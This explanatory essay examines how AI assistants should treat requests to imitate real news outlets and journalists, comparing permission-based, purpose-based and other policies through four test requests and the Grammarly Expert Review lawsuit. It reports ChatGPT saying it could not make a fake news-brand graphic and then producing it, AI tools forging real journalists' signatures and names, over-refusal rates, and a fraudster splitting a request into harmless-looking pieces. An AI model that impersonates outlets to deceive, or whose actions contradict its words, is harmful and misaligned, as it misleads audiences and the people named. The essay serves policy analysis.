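# How AI Assistants Should Handle Requests to Imitate Real News Outlets and Journalists

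## What can be imitated, and who asks for it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce text, images, audio, video and web pages. Some users ask for work that looks or sounds as if it came from a real news organisation, such as an essay in the style of The Economist, a mock front page of the New York Times, or a BBC bulletin about an event that never happened. The person asking may be a comedian, a teacher, an emergency planner or a fraudster. The companies that build assistants therefore have to decide when an assistant should comply and what, if anything, it should change. An "outlet" here means a real, named news organisation such as the BBC, not an invented newspaper.

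### Masthead, byline and house style

A request can borrow three separate things from an outlet, and readers draw a different conclusion from each.

The masthead is the name, logo and layout by which readers recognise an outlet in print, online or on air, such as The New York Times's blackletter title. Readers who see a masthead assume that the outlet's editors checked the content and that its lawyers will answer for it. Much of this trust comes from appearance. Alex Mahadevan, who directs a media-literacy programme, used ChatGPT to build a website for a made-up newspaper, the Suncoast Sentinel, for the journalism institute Poynter (2023). He remarked that most people judge a news site by how legitimate it looks, though this is a practitioner's impression and not a measured finding.

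A byline names the journalist who wrote a piece. Here the term also covers an anchor's or reporter's face or voice, since viewers recognise broadcasters that way. A byline gives readers a person to credit or blame. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The life, death and rebirth of an AI-generated news outlet* describes a reader who objected to a story on BNN Breaking, a news site that relied heavily on AI. The reader wrote to Kasturi Chakraborty, the journalist in India whose byline was on the story, "You should be utterly ashamed of yourself."

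An invented byline can also deceive. *Fake-Journalisten* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes how an influence operation from Iran used ChatGPT to place nearly 100 pieces in real online media under the names of seven nonexistent journalists. The editors who ran those pieces had no track record to go on. A real journalist's byline comes with a track record, and the journalist has to deal with the complaints.

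House style means an outlet's habits of tone, structure, spelling and usage, apart from its name and logo. The Economist's includes dry jokes and British spelling. House style is weak evidence of where a text came from, because journalists carry their habits to new employers and students copy admired prose as an exercise. The Economist prints most of its articles without bylines, so an imitation of its prose usually doesn't point to a particular writer.

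The three can occur together. May's *Now AI isn't just faking art, it's faking artists' signatures as well* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has put real cartoonists' signatures on imitation New Yorker cartoons. One of them, a drawing of Dolly Parton and Tim Curry among the clouds, had Brendan Loper's signature, "BLOPER", in the corner. A signature is a cartoonist's byline, and arguably matters more than a written one. The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026) quotes the journalist Andrew Deck, who calls signatures "more than a byline" at a time when cartoons regularly circulate without their original context. Without that context, the signature may be the only clue to who drew the cartoon.

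### Four requests

Four requests will serve as test cases from here on, under the same letters.

- A: Rewrite my own essay on water prices in The Economist's style.
- B: Make a New York Times front page announcing that the mayor has banned Mondays.
- C: Write a BBC bulletin about a dam failure for a county flood exercise.
- D: Make a screenshot of a BBC News page, with a real correspondent's byline, saying that a named bank has stopped withdrawals.

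Request A imitates only a house style, and the facts and opinions are the user's own. Request B needs the masthead because the joke depends on a solemn newspaper reporting something absurd. Request C uses the BBC's name and the style of its bulletins but no journalist's identity, and the exercise's participants presumably know that the dam is intact. Request D combines masthead, byline and house style with a false claim that could start a run on the bank.

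Request B is for parody, the imitation of a recognisable original for comment or comic effect. Satire mocks people or events and need not imitate a particular outlet. A user who ridicules the mayor's working week in a column under their own name is writing satire without imitating anyone. A satirist can therefore often do without a real masthead, but a parody of the New York Times needs something close to the paper's own.

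Request D would produce a spoofed outlet, which is a page, image or clip falsely presented as the work of a real outlet. Whoever sends it probably has a deceptive purpose, meaning they want an audience to believe that a real outlet or journalist produced the content. But a bank's security trainer might want the same screenshot to show staff how a rumour starts, and a hoaxer could send request C word for word, including the flood exercise. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation, intent or later use of the output.

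### From pasted text to a working web page

The medium affects how convincing an imitation is. If an assistant answers request D with text in a chat window, the result is a few sentences under the words "BBC News". Anyone could have typed them, so a person who receives them in a message has little reason to believe that the BBC wrote them.

An image can also reproduce the logo, typeface and layout, and it can be shared without the web address that a suspicious reader would check. Image generators used to garble lettering, which spoiled most attempts at a newspaper page. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a generator that could reliably place text in pictures, which matters for imitating front pages because they are mostly text.

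A broadcast clip adds a face and a voice. If the voice is cloned from a real correspondent, the clip attributes the report to that person even when no name appears on the screen. Ghaedi and Sidibe (2025), in *Fact check*, describe dozens of TikTok videos about an airline crash in which AI avatars dressed as CNN or BBC reporters gave fake casualty numbers. Many stayed up for hours. They note that news studios suit the technology because a static set has fewer of the odd hand movements and shifting backgrounds that often reveal AI video. Comedians use the same tools, as in one popular clip where a synthetic anchor reports from beside a pothole so deep that motorcycles disappear into it.

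A working web page has an address, links and older stories, and both people and software can read it. In October 2026, NPR, the American public radio network, tested ChatGPT with questions about competitive races for the US House of Representatives. ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local news in 19 responses, about half the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about a single candidate, and labelled them "news articles" in its source code. The Beacon imitated local news in general rather than a real outlet, but a counterfeit BBC page at a live address could also reach readers through an assistant's citations, without anyone forwarding it.

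### What determines the response

An assistant's response to a request depends on its developer's written rules, the model's training, separate filters on prompts and outputs, and the instructions of the business that deploys the assistant.

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, OpenAI (2025) told the models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or "safe completion", meaning an answer that helps only as far as it safely can. Developers are the businesses and programmers who build products on a model. OpenAI ranks its own instructions above those of developers, and developers' above users'. Developers and users can override the defaults in the Model Spec but not its hard rules. Tone and style are defaults, so the rules on them don't prevent a model from fulfilling request A.

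Training only gets a model to follow the rules approximately. OpenAI explains that training may lag behind a new version of its Model Spec or accidentally teach habits that contradict it, and that it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently when a request is unlike its training examples. A fictional disaster bulletin in the BBC's name could easily be such a request.

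Filters are programs that inspect what goes into a generator and what comes out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes one check on the user's request before it reaches the image generator, another on all the text and pictures that go in, and another on the finished image before the user sees it. For its video generator Sora 2, OpenAI also runs video frames and audio transcripts through safety models. Because a transcript records only words, checking it alone would not catch a clone of a correspondent's voice.

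The business that deploys the assistant can also change the outcome. A county emergency office might set up an assistant with standing instructions that its users write drills and that every script must open with the word "exercise". Request C would then be routine. In a general chat app, the assistant would have only the user's word that the script was for a drill. Technical settings also differ between products. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained that the company's image service blocked finished pictures even on its "low" moderation setting, although ChatGPT always produced them. The filter had classed those pictures as sexual, and they had nothing to do with news.

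These layers can contradict one another because they work from different information. A model can use the whole conversation, including the user's explanation about the flood exercise, while a final filter may have little more than a picture of a BBC page reporting a dam failure. An image tool can also produce a graphic that the model has refused in text. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused* reports that in an August 2026 test by the German newsroom CORRECTIV, ChatGPT wrote that it could not help make a graphic imitating a real news brand, then generated it anyway.

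The limits can also depend on the kind of document. In a reporter's 2025 test for Axios' *Scammers may benefit from ChatGPT's new image tool*, ChatGPT's image generator agreed to add a real coffee chain's logo to a fake receipt, making it more believable, but would not copy a New Jersey driver's licence, although both items imitate a real issuer. The tool could likewise allow or refuse a fake front page or news screenshot, depending on whether anyone at OpenAI had thought of it.

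### Mistakes in both directions

In a red-team test, researchers ask a system for harmful output to see whether it refuses. For example, they might send request D to several assistants and count the screenshots they produce. An assistant can also fail by over-refusing, which means refusing a legitimate request, such as turning down the county's flood exercise because the script mentions a disaster.

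Safeguards that block more forbidden output also tend to refuse more acceptable requests. OpenAI (2025) measured both errors for its GPT-4o image generator, using thousands of conversations in which testers had tried to get around the safeguards. When the chat model could refuse requests, rather than leaving the job to filters alone, the rate of forbidden output fell from 4.5% to 2.9%, but the rate of over-refusal rose much more, from 5.9% to 14.4%. Ordinary users would see different rates because most of them aren't trying to get around the safeguards.

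It is also hard to tell from an overall safety score how readily an image generator makes fake news pages. For Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that about 1% of prompts designed to break its rules led to an unsafe image that the safeguards missed. The results cover categories such as sexual content, hate, violence and politics, but include no separate figure for imitations of news outlets. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes*, from December 2026, reports that ChatGPT's new image generator readily makes fake front pages of real newspapers.

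How much a wrongly granted request matters depends partly on added capability, meaning what the assistant lets a deceiver do beyond what other tools already allow. Anyone who can edit a web page's text in a browser can already change a BBC headline and take a screenshot, so for request D an assistant may mainly add speed. A convincing newscast used to be much harder to make. "The barrier to entry is practically gone," the digital forensics specialist Hany Farid told Ghaedi and Sidibe. "You don't need a studio."

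An assistant can also comply and mark the result. A visible label is text or a symbol that identifies the content as AI-made, parody or an exercise, such as "EXERCISE ONLY" across the top of the dam bulletin. A provenance mark is a machine-readable signal that records where content came from. OpenAI attaches two provenance marks to its images that a person scrolling past would not notice, metadata in an industry format called C2PA and an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind called SynthID.

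### Four views

People hold roughly four views on these requests. The permission view is that an assistant should reproduce a real masthead or byline only when the outlet or journalist has agreed. The purpose view rules out deception, so an assistant may use a masthead for an honest purpose but should refuse when the user appears to want an audience to believe the result is real. The third view, imitation by default, is that the assistant should comply unless it has a specific reason to expect serious harm, and that the person who publishes the result is responsible for it. The fourth view is that the assistant should help with most such requests but change the output, for instance by inventing a masthead or adding a visible label, so that nobody mistakes it for the outlet's own work.

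## The view that real mastheads and bylines need permission

Under the permission view, an assistant should decline to produce a New York Times front page or an article under a real reporter's byline unless the paper or the reporter has agreed. This applies whatever the user's reasons, and even if the content is true. The assistant can still imitate an outlet's house style without permission.

### The case for asking first

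An outlet's reputation takes years to build, and people want to use its masthead because of that reputation. The person making request D could put the claim about the bank under an invented name, but few readers would act on it. Many more might if it carried the BBC's name, while the BBC would gain nothing and risk losing readers' trust. On this view, using the name without permission is wrong even when nobody is fooled, much as borrowing a car without asking is wrong even if it comes back undamaged.

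The journalist has more to lose than the outlet. A correspondent whose byline appeared on the bank story would get complaints about an article they had never seen. The BBC could publish a denial on its own site, while a freelancer might have only a social media account. Either denial would have to reach the people who saw the forgery.

A user may tell the assistant that a page is for a drill or a joke, but people who receive a forwarded picture of the page won't see that explanation. Permission doesn't prevent this, but it does mean that the outlet or journalist whose name is at risk has accepted the risk.

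Complaining afterwards is a poor substitute for requiring permission. In August 2025, a Russian campaign circulated AI-generated videos under the name and logo of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. *Russia's Latest Target*, by Maitland and Sadeghi, reports that NewsGuard reported the videos to X and Bluesky on the day they appeared and had heard from neither four days later. When the article was written, all 41 posts they had found on X were still up, as were three of the ten on Bluesky. "We resent being impersonated," they wrote, objecting that the work of finding and reporting such fakes falls on journalists, researchers and the public. The episode shows why an outlet would rather stop a fake before anyone makes it, but it doesn't specifically support requiring permission, because a rule against deception would also have covered these videos.

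Public broadcasters have raised a related complaint. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), had journalists at 22 broadcasters check more than 3,000 answers that four assistants gave to questions about the news. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant issue, and a third had serious sourcing problems. An assistant that misreports a BBC story and credits the BBC can damage its reputation without anyone requesting an imitation. The EBU and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA also campaigned in 2025 for AI companies to use news content only with the originator's authorisation. But a made-up front page needn't contain any of the outlet's articles, so publishers could win that demand and still find their mastheads on hoaxes.

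### Grammarly's "Expert Review"

In 2026, journalists were drawn into a public dispute over editing software and consent to the use of their names. In August 2025, the writing assistant Grammarly had added a tool named Expert Review for subscribers paying $12 a month. Grammarly has 40 million daily users by the company's count, and its owner has called itself Superhuman since October 2025.

According to Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), a user who submitted a draft to Grammarly saw messages that the software was "reading your text" and "finding experts to review your piece". The software then displayed "Applying ideas from" a named person, with a short biography. Comments appeared beside particular passages, each with an expert's name and advice such as "Sharpen the opening". Clicking on a comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by that person,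 and a button inserted sample text into the draft.

The experts included the novelist Stephen King, the technology journalist Kara Swisher and the New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill, along with dead authors such as Carl Sagan. According to the complaint, Superhuman used hundreds of names without asking or telling the people. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, learned from a report in The Verge that he was among them and tried the tool on a colleague's draft. In *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*, Newton recounts that the tool used the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, to suggest opening with sensory imagery such as "chalk dust in the air". Under Swisher's name, it suggested adding a digression. When Newton sent a screenshot to Swisher, her reply began, "You rapacious information and identity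 thieves".

The company disclaimed any affiliation with the experts or endorsement by them, but Newton found the disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page. Swisher's name appeared in blue beside the advice, so anyone who received only a screenshot would have seen the name without the disclaimer.

Julia Angwin, an investigative journalist who founded the technology newsroom The Markup, learned from Newton's column that Grammarly was using her name too. Some of the advice under her name was bland, but *Why I'm suing Grammarly* (Angwin, 2026) also describes a suggestion for a news article about hospital websites that sent patients' health information to Facebook. The tool proposed replacing the first sentence with a scene about an invented patient called Laura, and offered a button to paste it in. "Making up lies to insert into a news article is not editing," Angwin wrote. A reporter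 who pressed the button would have put a fabrication into a news story, apparently on the advice of a well-known investigative journalist.

Superhuman first offered to remove any expert who emailed to opt out. But experts had to know about the tool to object, and those who had died could not opt out. Defector's *vindicated at last in my years long loathing of grammarly* points out that there was no list of names to search, so writers had to sign up and use the tool to see whom it suggested. Ryan (2026), in *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants*, objected that the company was leaving it to "the people harmed" to stop the harm. Under the permission view, the company should have asked first, because an owner's silence should count as refusal.

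On March 11, 2026, the company announced that it was disabling the feature, and Angwin filed her suit the same day. Shishir Mehrotra, Superhuman's chief executive, told Times Higher Education that the announcement came before the filing and that the feature had seen "very little usage" (*Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities*, 2026). He apologised, called the legal claims "without merit" and said the company was working on a new version.

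Mehrotra defended the tool by saying that it drew on public information to make suggestions "inspired by the published work of influential voices". He was claiming that these people had influenced the suggestions, not that they had taken part. In a later podcast interview, covered in PR Daily's *Grammarly CEO defends tool that cloned journalists in podcast interview*, he said that some users want feedback from the people they admire. The host was Nilay Patel of The Verge, whose name the tool had also used. According to *Sloppelgängers*, an essay on the interview, Patel asked three times what Superhuman should pay him for his name. Mehrotra answered that people whose work is used should get attribution. That would be a good answer to a charge of plagiarism, but Patel's complaint was that the company had attributed to him something he hadn't written, and more attribution would make that worse.

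John Kaag, a philosophy professor at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that the "inspired by" defence was "garbage". He argued that Superhuman used scholars' names to make the feedback seem more credible. Kaag had lent his own name to a chatbot about Henry David Thoreau's *Walden*, but he did so under a contract with the company Rebind and spent 30 hours recording commentary, which the chatbot quotes verbatim. His example suggests that permission is workable for a product built around a few experts. Getting permission for hundreds of names would be much slower and more expensive, which may be why Superhuman didn't seek it.

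Angwin is suing on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the tool used without consent. Her main claims rest on the right of publicity, which in New York and California limits the commercial use of a person's identity. She alleges that she and the others lost control of their names and received no payment, and that a user who got a bad grade after taking advice presented as hers might blame her. She also alleges that Superhuman designed the tool to make customers believe the experts were involved in the comments, or at least associated with them. The company has said it will fight the suit. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists the case before Judge John G. Koeltl in the federal court for the Southern District of New York.

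Angwin also wants a federal right of publicity to replace the patchwork of state laws, some of which apply only to advertising and some of which protect only celebrities. In a New York Times essay that FlowingData's *why sue grammarly* (2026) excerpts, she describes a "global crisis of consent." She considers the No Fakes Act, a Senate bill against AI replicas of people made without their consent, too narrow. Authors Alliance, a group that speaks for authors, is more cautious about new law in *Will the Grammarly Lawsuit Show Us Yet Another Area Where Existing Law* (2026). It is glad that Angwin probably has a remedy already and for that reason advises lawmakers to "tread carefully" before adding to it.

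### Selling advice and forging an article

The Grammarly dispute supports the permission view less than it first appears to, because Expert Review didn't forge anyone's article. Superhuman chose the names, attached them to editing advice and sold that advice to the person reading it. In request D, the user chooses the name, the text is a news report, and the people who might be misled are outsiders who never see the assistant. Even if a reporter had pasted Laura into an article, it would have appeared under the reporter's own byline, and its readers would never have seen Angwin's name.

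The two wrongs are also serious for different reasons. The objection to Expert Review is largely commercial. Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, distinguishes copying someone's creative work, a copyright matter, from using their identity. Angwin's case is about using identity to sell subscriptions, and LegalReader quotes her complaint that Superhuman was selling "an imposter version of my hard-earned expertise". A forger who posts a false bank story under a correspondent's name may sell nothing. The correspondent is still worse off than Angwin was, because a false report of a bank's collapse could end a reporter's career, whereas bad writing advice embarrasses an editor.

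The point about consent still applies. Angwin and the correspondent both find words under their names that they never wrote and had no chance to refuse. If Superhuman should have asked Angwin before attributing a writing tip to her, it is hard to explain why an assistant needn't ask the correspondent before attributing a news report to them.

Newton raises a case that is harder for the permission view. Anyone can paste a draft into a chatbot and ask it to "edit this the way Casey Newton would", and the chatbot will do it without asking him. He thinks Expert Review was worse because Superhuman took something every large language model can do and "turned it into a product feature", though he finds the distinction narrower than he would like. Requiring permission for the byline, but not the style, gives a clearer answer. Edits in Newton's manner are like request A because they imitate habits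 that nobody owns. The assistant needs his agreement if it signs the comments "Casey Newton" or puts his name at the top of the finished column.

### Faces and logos

Some image and video tools already require consent for a person's likeness. In OpenAI's video app Sora, which PR Daily reports the company ended in 2026, people who wanted to appear in videos recorded their own face and voice and chose who could use them. OpenAI set a weaker rule for its GPT-4o image generator in 2025, letting users depict adult public figures unless those people opted out. Superhuman later offered its experts roughly the same opt-out.

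In practice, logos have had less protection than faces, as ChatGPT's fake coffee-chain receipt and its graphic for CORRECTIV showed. It could therefore be harder to get an assistant to reproduce a news anchor's face than the network's logo.

One reason to treat people differently from companies is that people can't abandon their names. A company can rebrand, as Grammarly's owner did, and it has staff to handle complaints. Angwin's lawyers quote a California Supreme Court opinion that places protection of name and likeness at "the heart of the law of privacy", and a newspaper has no private life to protect. Courts also separate publicity claims from trademark claims. *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (Tushnet, 2025) describes a case in the same New York court in which people whose voices an AI company had cloned could pursue their publicity claims but not their trademark claims.

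Outlets are also powerful institutions that the public needs to be able to criticise and mock. A columnist may be powerful too, but most reporters aren't, and few jokes depend on naming a particular reporter.

The difference between imitating an outlet and imitating a person is smaller when the outlet is small. The fake NewsGuard videos included a claim that its editors had taken $150,000 to publish a report. The videos used the company's logo, but the accusation was against particular people. Imitating a local paper with three reporters can affect those reporters in much the same way.

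It weakens further if the concern is for readers. Many people trust the BBC but can't name any of its correspondents, so the masthead on the bank page would probably mislead more of them than the byline would. That favours protecting mastheads first, whereas concern for the person named favours bylines. A developer that restricts imitation of real faces but not logos has in effect put the person named ahead of readers.

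### The outlet's veto

If applied strictly, the permission view would let outlets decide who may parody them. A newspaper has little reason to approve a mock front page that ridicules its own coverage, and if it approved only gentle mockery, harsher critics would have to work without the assistant. Request B is a milder case because its target is the mayor. Even so, someone at the Times would have to review a stranger's joke about Mondays. The Times probably wouldn't reply, and under this view the assistant would then have to refuse.

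Permission is also hard to check. A designer at the Times who wants a draft layout is entitled to use the masthead, but the assistant can't confirm who is asking. Developers could keep a register of outlets and journalists who have agreed to particular uses. That would suit a large publisher with a licensing department, but there may be nobody left to ask at a newspaper that closed decades ago.

Defenders of the view can reply by exempting parody. This allows request B, where the headline is absurd enough that the assistant needs little judgement to recognise the joke. "Mayor resigns" under the same masthead is harder, because it could be a joke or a hoax, and a hoaxer can also call it parody. The assistant would have to guess what the user intends and what readers would believe, and requiring permission was appealing in large part because it avoided such guesses.

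Another reply is to require consent only for bylines. Parodists would lose little, since the story about Mondays works as well under an invented reporter's name. Someone who wants to parody a famous columnist, though, would still need that columnist's agreement. This version best fits the Grammarly complaints, which came from people and concerned their own names. The table shows what each version implies for the four requests.

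| Request | Strict permission | Parody exempt | Bylines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: essay in The Economist's style | Comply | Comply | Comply |
| B: Times front page on Mondays | Refuse unless the Times agrees | Comply | Comply |
| C: BBC bulletin for a flood exercise | Refuse unless the BBC agrees | Refuse unless the BBC agrees | Comply |
| D: BBC page about the bank, with a real byline | Refuse unless the BBC and the correspondent agree | Refuse unless the BBC and the correspondent agree | Refuse unless the correspondent agrees |

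For request C, the county could ask the BBC for permission or use an invented broadcaster. An invented one would usually be enough, unless the exercise tests how people respond to a source they already trust. A security trainer who makes request D has the same choice but a stronger reason to want the real masthead.

The bylines-only version also fails on Request D. A fraudster who is refused can ask again with a made-up correspondent, and the assistant would then have no reason under this rule to refuse. The real correspondent would be safe, but the bank's customers would still see what looked like a BBC report saying they could no longer withdraw their money.

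## The view that a deceptive purpose decides

Under the purpose view, the reason to refuse request D is that the fraudster means to deceive the bank's customers, and replacing the real correspondent with an invented one doesn't change that. Request B is acceptable without the Times's approval, because the user expects readers to know that the paper never ran a story about Mondays. The flood exercise is also acceptable if the county is telling the truth.

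People judge disguises in much the same way. An actor can wear a police uniform on stage, but a burglar who wears one to get into a house does wrong, and whether the police lent the uniform hardly matters in either case. The drawback of this view is that outlets lose control over their names. If a borrowed masthead misleads nobody, the assistant has done nothing wrong, and an outlet that objects has to complain to the user.

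Some deception is useful, though. Suppose the bank's security trainer emails the fake BBC page to staff without warning, to see who forwards it. The trainer wants the staff to believe the page, at least briefly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its assistant Claude, defines deception as creating false beliefs that people "haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to" if they understood what was happening. The definition was written for Claude's own statements, but it also fits the trainer's case. Employees who know that their employer runs security tests might agree to this one, but the bank's customers wouldn't, and they could see the page if an employee forwards it outside the company.

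### What OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* comes close to stating the purpose view. In the version that took effect on November 12, 2026, the disinformation clause forbids impersonating real people or entities "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin", but exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". A separate clause on deceptive campaigns names media outlets alongside people and organisations, and it too applies only to users who impersonate them to mislead.

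Anthropic's clause on elections, by contrast, has no wording about the user's aim. It covers content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official or news outlet. A comedian who posts an unlabelled Times front page about a real candidate could break this rule by accident if the page looks real enough. The clause doesn't repeat the parody exemption, although a clearly labelled parody presumably doesn't "falsely appear" to come from a real source.

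It is also unclear whether an absurd headline, as in request B, counts as clear disclosure. If it does, the exemption adds little, because a user who expects readers to see the joke isn't trying to mislead them. If Anthropic means a written label, cautious users can add "PARODY" to the page and not have to argue about their intentions or depend on the joke being obvious.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, are shorter and less exact. They forbid "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" without defining impersonation, and they don't mention news outlets or make an exception for parody. OpenAI introduces the list by ruling out uses that manipulate or deceive people, so it probably means deceptive impersonation. But the policies don't make clear whether a county planner's mock BBC bulletin would count, or whether impersonation covers organisations at all.

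OpenAI also forbids using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or a voice, without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This rule would protect a BBC correspondent whose voice a user had cloned, but not the BBC's logo. It is closer to the permission view, since the correspondent's consent decides whether the use is allowed and the user's aim is irrelevant. A fan who clones an anchor's voice without her consent for an affectionate tribute breaks the rule if listeners could mistake the clone for the anchor.

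OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, an undated page, lets people publish writing they produced with its models, such as books or stories, if they attribute it to their own name or company. They must also disclose the role of AI so clearly that "no reader could possibly miss" it. Under those terms, the water-prices essay in request A may imitate The Economist as closely as the user likes, as long as it appears under the user's name.

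Both companies used to give consent a larger role. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) barred users from impersonating real entities to mislead others "without consent or legal right". It had no parody exemption, so a parodist without consent would have had to know whether the law provided a right. The current text drops consent and exempts disclosed parody. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), a product that simulated another person needed either that person's explicit consent or a clear label reading "simulated" or "parody", except for chatbots of historical public figures. Under a rule like that, the makers of Grammarly's Expert Review would have had to either get Julia Angwin's consent or label the advice given in her name as simulated. OpenAI's 2026 text has no labelling option, and none of the changes listed in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) concerns impersonation.

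Anthropic dropped its ban on all campaign and lobbying content because users complained that it also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), the company said it would instead prohibit uses that were deceptive or disruptive to democratic processes, or that targeted voters. A ban on imitation BBC bulletins would have the same problem as the old policy, because it would stop the flood exercise as well as some hoaxers.

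The latest revision came after state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Anthropic already prohibited this, but the rules were spread across several sections, so it combined them into a single section on deceptive campaigns. That section also bars misrepresenting the origin of content planted in the sources that search engines and AI systems draw on for answers. This would cover a fake BBC page meant for an AI assistant to cite.

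Meanwhile, Anthropic has relaxed its rules for people who use Claude to produce real journalism. In 2024 it listed automatically published journalistic content as a high-risk use, so publishers had to disclose that AI was involved. Journalism is no longer on that list, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*.

The table compares the clauses.

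| Clause | Covers organisations? | Depends on intent? | Mentions news outlets? | Exempts parody? | Requires disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2026, impersonation | Unclear | Probably, from context | No | No | No |
| OpenAI 2026, likeness | No | No, only on possible confusion | No | No | No, but requires consent |
| Anthropic 2026, disinformation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if clearly disclosed | Only for the exemption |
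| Anthropic 2026, deceptive campaigns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not separately | Of sponsorship, in persuasive content |
| Anthropic 2026, elections | Yes | No, only on false appearance | Yes | Not separately | Of synthetic media |
| Anthropic 2024, misinformation | Yes | Yes, absent consent or legal right | No | No | No |
| OpenAI 2023, simulated people | No | No | No | Yes, if labelled | Label or consent |

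All of these are rules for users, who know their own purposes. A user can tell whether they are impersonating the BBC "in order to mislead", and a company can form a view later from several weeks of an account's activity. The assistant has to respond at once, usually on the evidence of a single conversation. It may therefore be unable to apply a rule that makes sense for the user.

### What an assistant can tell from a request

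The main objection to the purpose view is that an assistant has to guess the purpose of a request, and users can easily invent one. If the words "for a county flood exercise" reliably produced a BBC bulletin, hoaxers would learn to type them, while an honest planner who didn't think to explain might get a refusal.

OpenAI researchers have described a similar problem in their own models. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests, two questions that asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem but refused the one that opened by asking how to light the charge. One pair of prompts can't show how common the problem is, but it could plausibly affect news requests too. A model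 might accept "Draft a BBC News item on a dam failure" and refuse "Write a fake BBC story about a dam failure", although the second user is only being more candid.

Still, Askell and colleagues argue that a stated purpose, even an unverified one, can make an innocent or malicious reading of a request more likely. It can also shift some responsibility for any harm onto a user who lied to get help.

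A user's stated reason should count only to the extent that honest people give it more often than dishonest people do. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of people who ask for a dam-failure bulletin are hoaxers, and that 60% of honest users but only 30% of hoaxers mention the county, the date of the drill and the agencies taking part. Among requests with those details, the share of hoaxers falls to about 1%. If hoaxers learn to supply the details as often as honest users do, the share returns to 2% and the details no longer help the assistant identify hoaxers.

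Evidence of a bad purpose is usually more reliable, since people have little reason to fake one. In an example from Askell and colleagues, Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but not to someone who asks "so that I can kill my sister". Claude may also stay wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user then claims to be joking. Similarly, an assistant has good reason to refuse someone who asks for a BBC page that will fool a bank's customers, and that reason may still hold if the user later says the page is for a training course.

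The setting can be better evidence of the user's purpose than anything the user types, since a hoaxer would first need access to the county's own drill-writing assistant. The assistant lacks that evidence in a general chat app, where it most needs a way to decide without knowing who is asking.

### Everyone who might send the same message

Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message in the same context, and choose the response that would be best across all of them. They argue that Claude's decisions about how to respond are more like policies than individual choices, because many people send it similar messages.

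The example is a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed. A few of the 1,000 users may want to hurt someone, but most are curious or want to avoid an accident. The information is easy to find and useful to know, so Claude should probably answer. It should be more hesitant if a user asks for detailed instructions for making such gases at home, because that user is more clearly seeking something harmful.

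Whether Claude should help depends on the potential harm and benefit as well as the share of users who are malicious. According to Askell and colleagues, some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse its help. Other tasks are fine even if most people asking mean harm, because malicious users could do little damage or the remaining users would benefit a great deal.

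The senders of request C might include emergency planners, teachers, novelists and a few hoaxers. Fraudsters probably make up a larger share of those who send request D, which names a real bank and a real correspondent, because a trainer who wants to show how rumours start can usually do it with a made-up bank. The assistant can notice this without deciding whether any particular user is lying.

Considering everyone who might send a request also helps when the request comes in pieces. A fraudster might ask for a page layout in the BBC's style, then a paragraph about a bank, then a correspondent's byline. Each piece looks harmless, so an assistant that considers only the latest message may supply them all. It is more likely to recognise request D if it considers who typically wants this sequence.

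If the assistant refuses, it can tell the user that most people who ask are probably honest, which is less insulting than an accusation. An honest planner could still lose the bulletin because of what strangers might do with it, which seems unfair. But airport screening also inconveniences honest passengers because of what others might do, and most people accept it when the inconvenience is small and the danger is serious. With request C, the planner can also use an invented broadcaster instead.

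Askell and colleagues add that Claude needn't act as if it were the only safeguard against misuse, so it can risk some mildly harmful mistakes. For fake news pages, the later safeguards include the platforms where people post them. Platforms can be slow to act, as NewsGuard found when it reported the fake videos made in its name. This is a reason for an assistant to be more careful when a page could do damage within hours, as a false report about a bank could.

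### A worked threshold

A small calculation shows how these considerations combine. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody should read them as estimates. Let p be the share of senders who are deceivers, b the benefit of help to each honest user, h the average harm done by each deceiver, and u the share of that harm that the assistant adds. Helping everyone is then better than refusing everyone if

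(1 − p) · b > p · u · h

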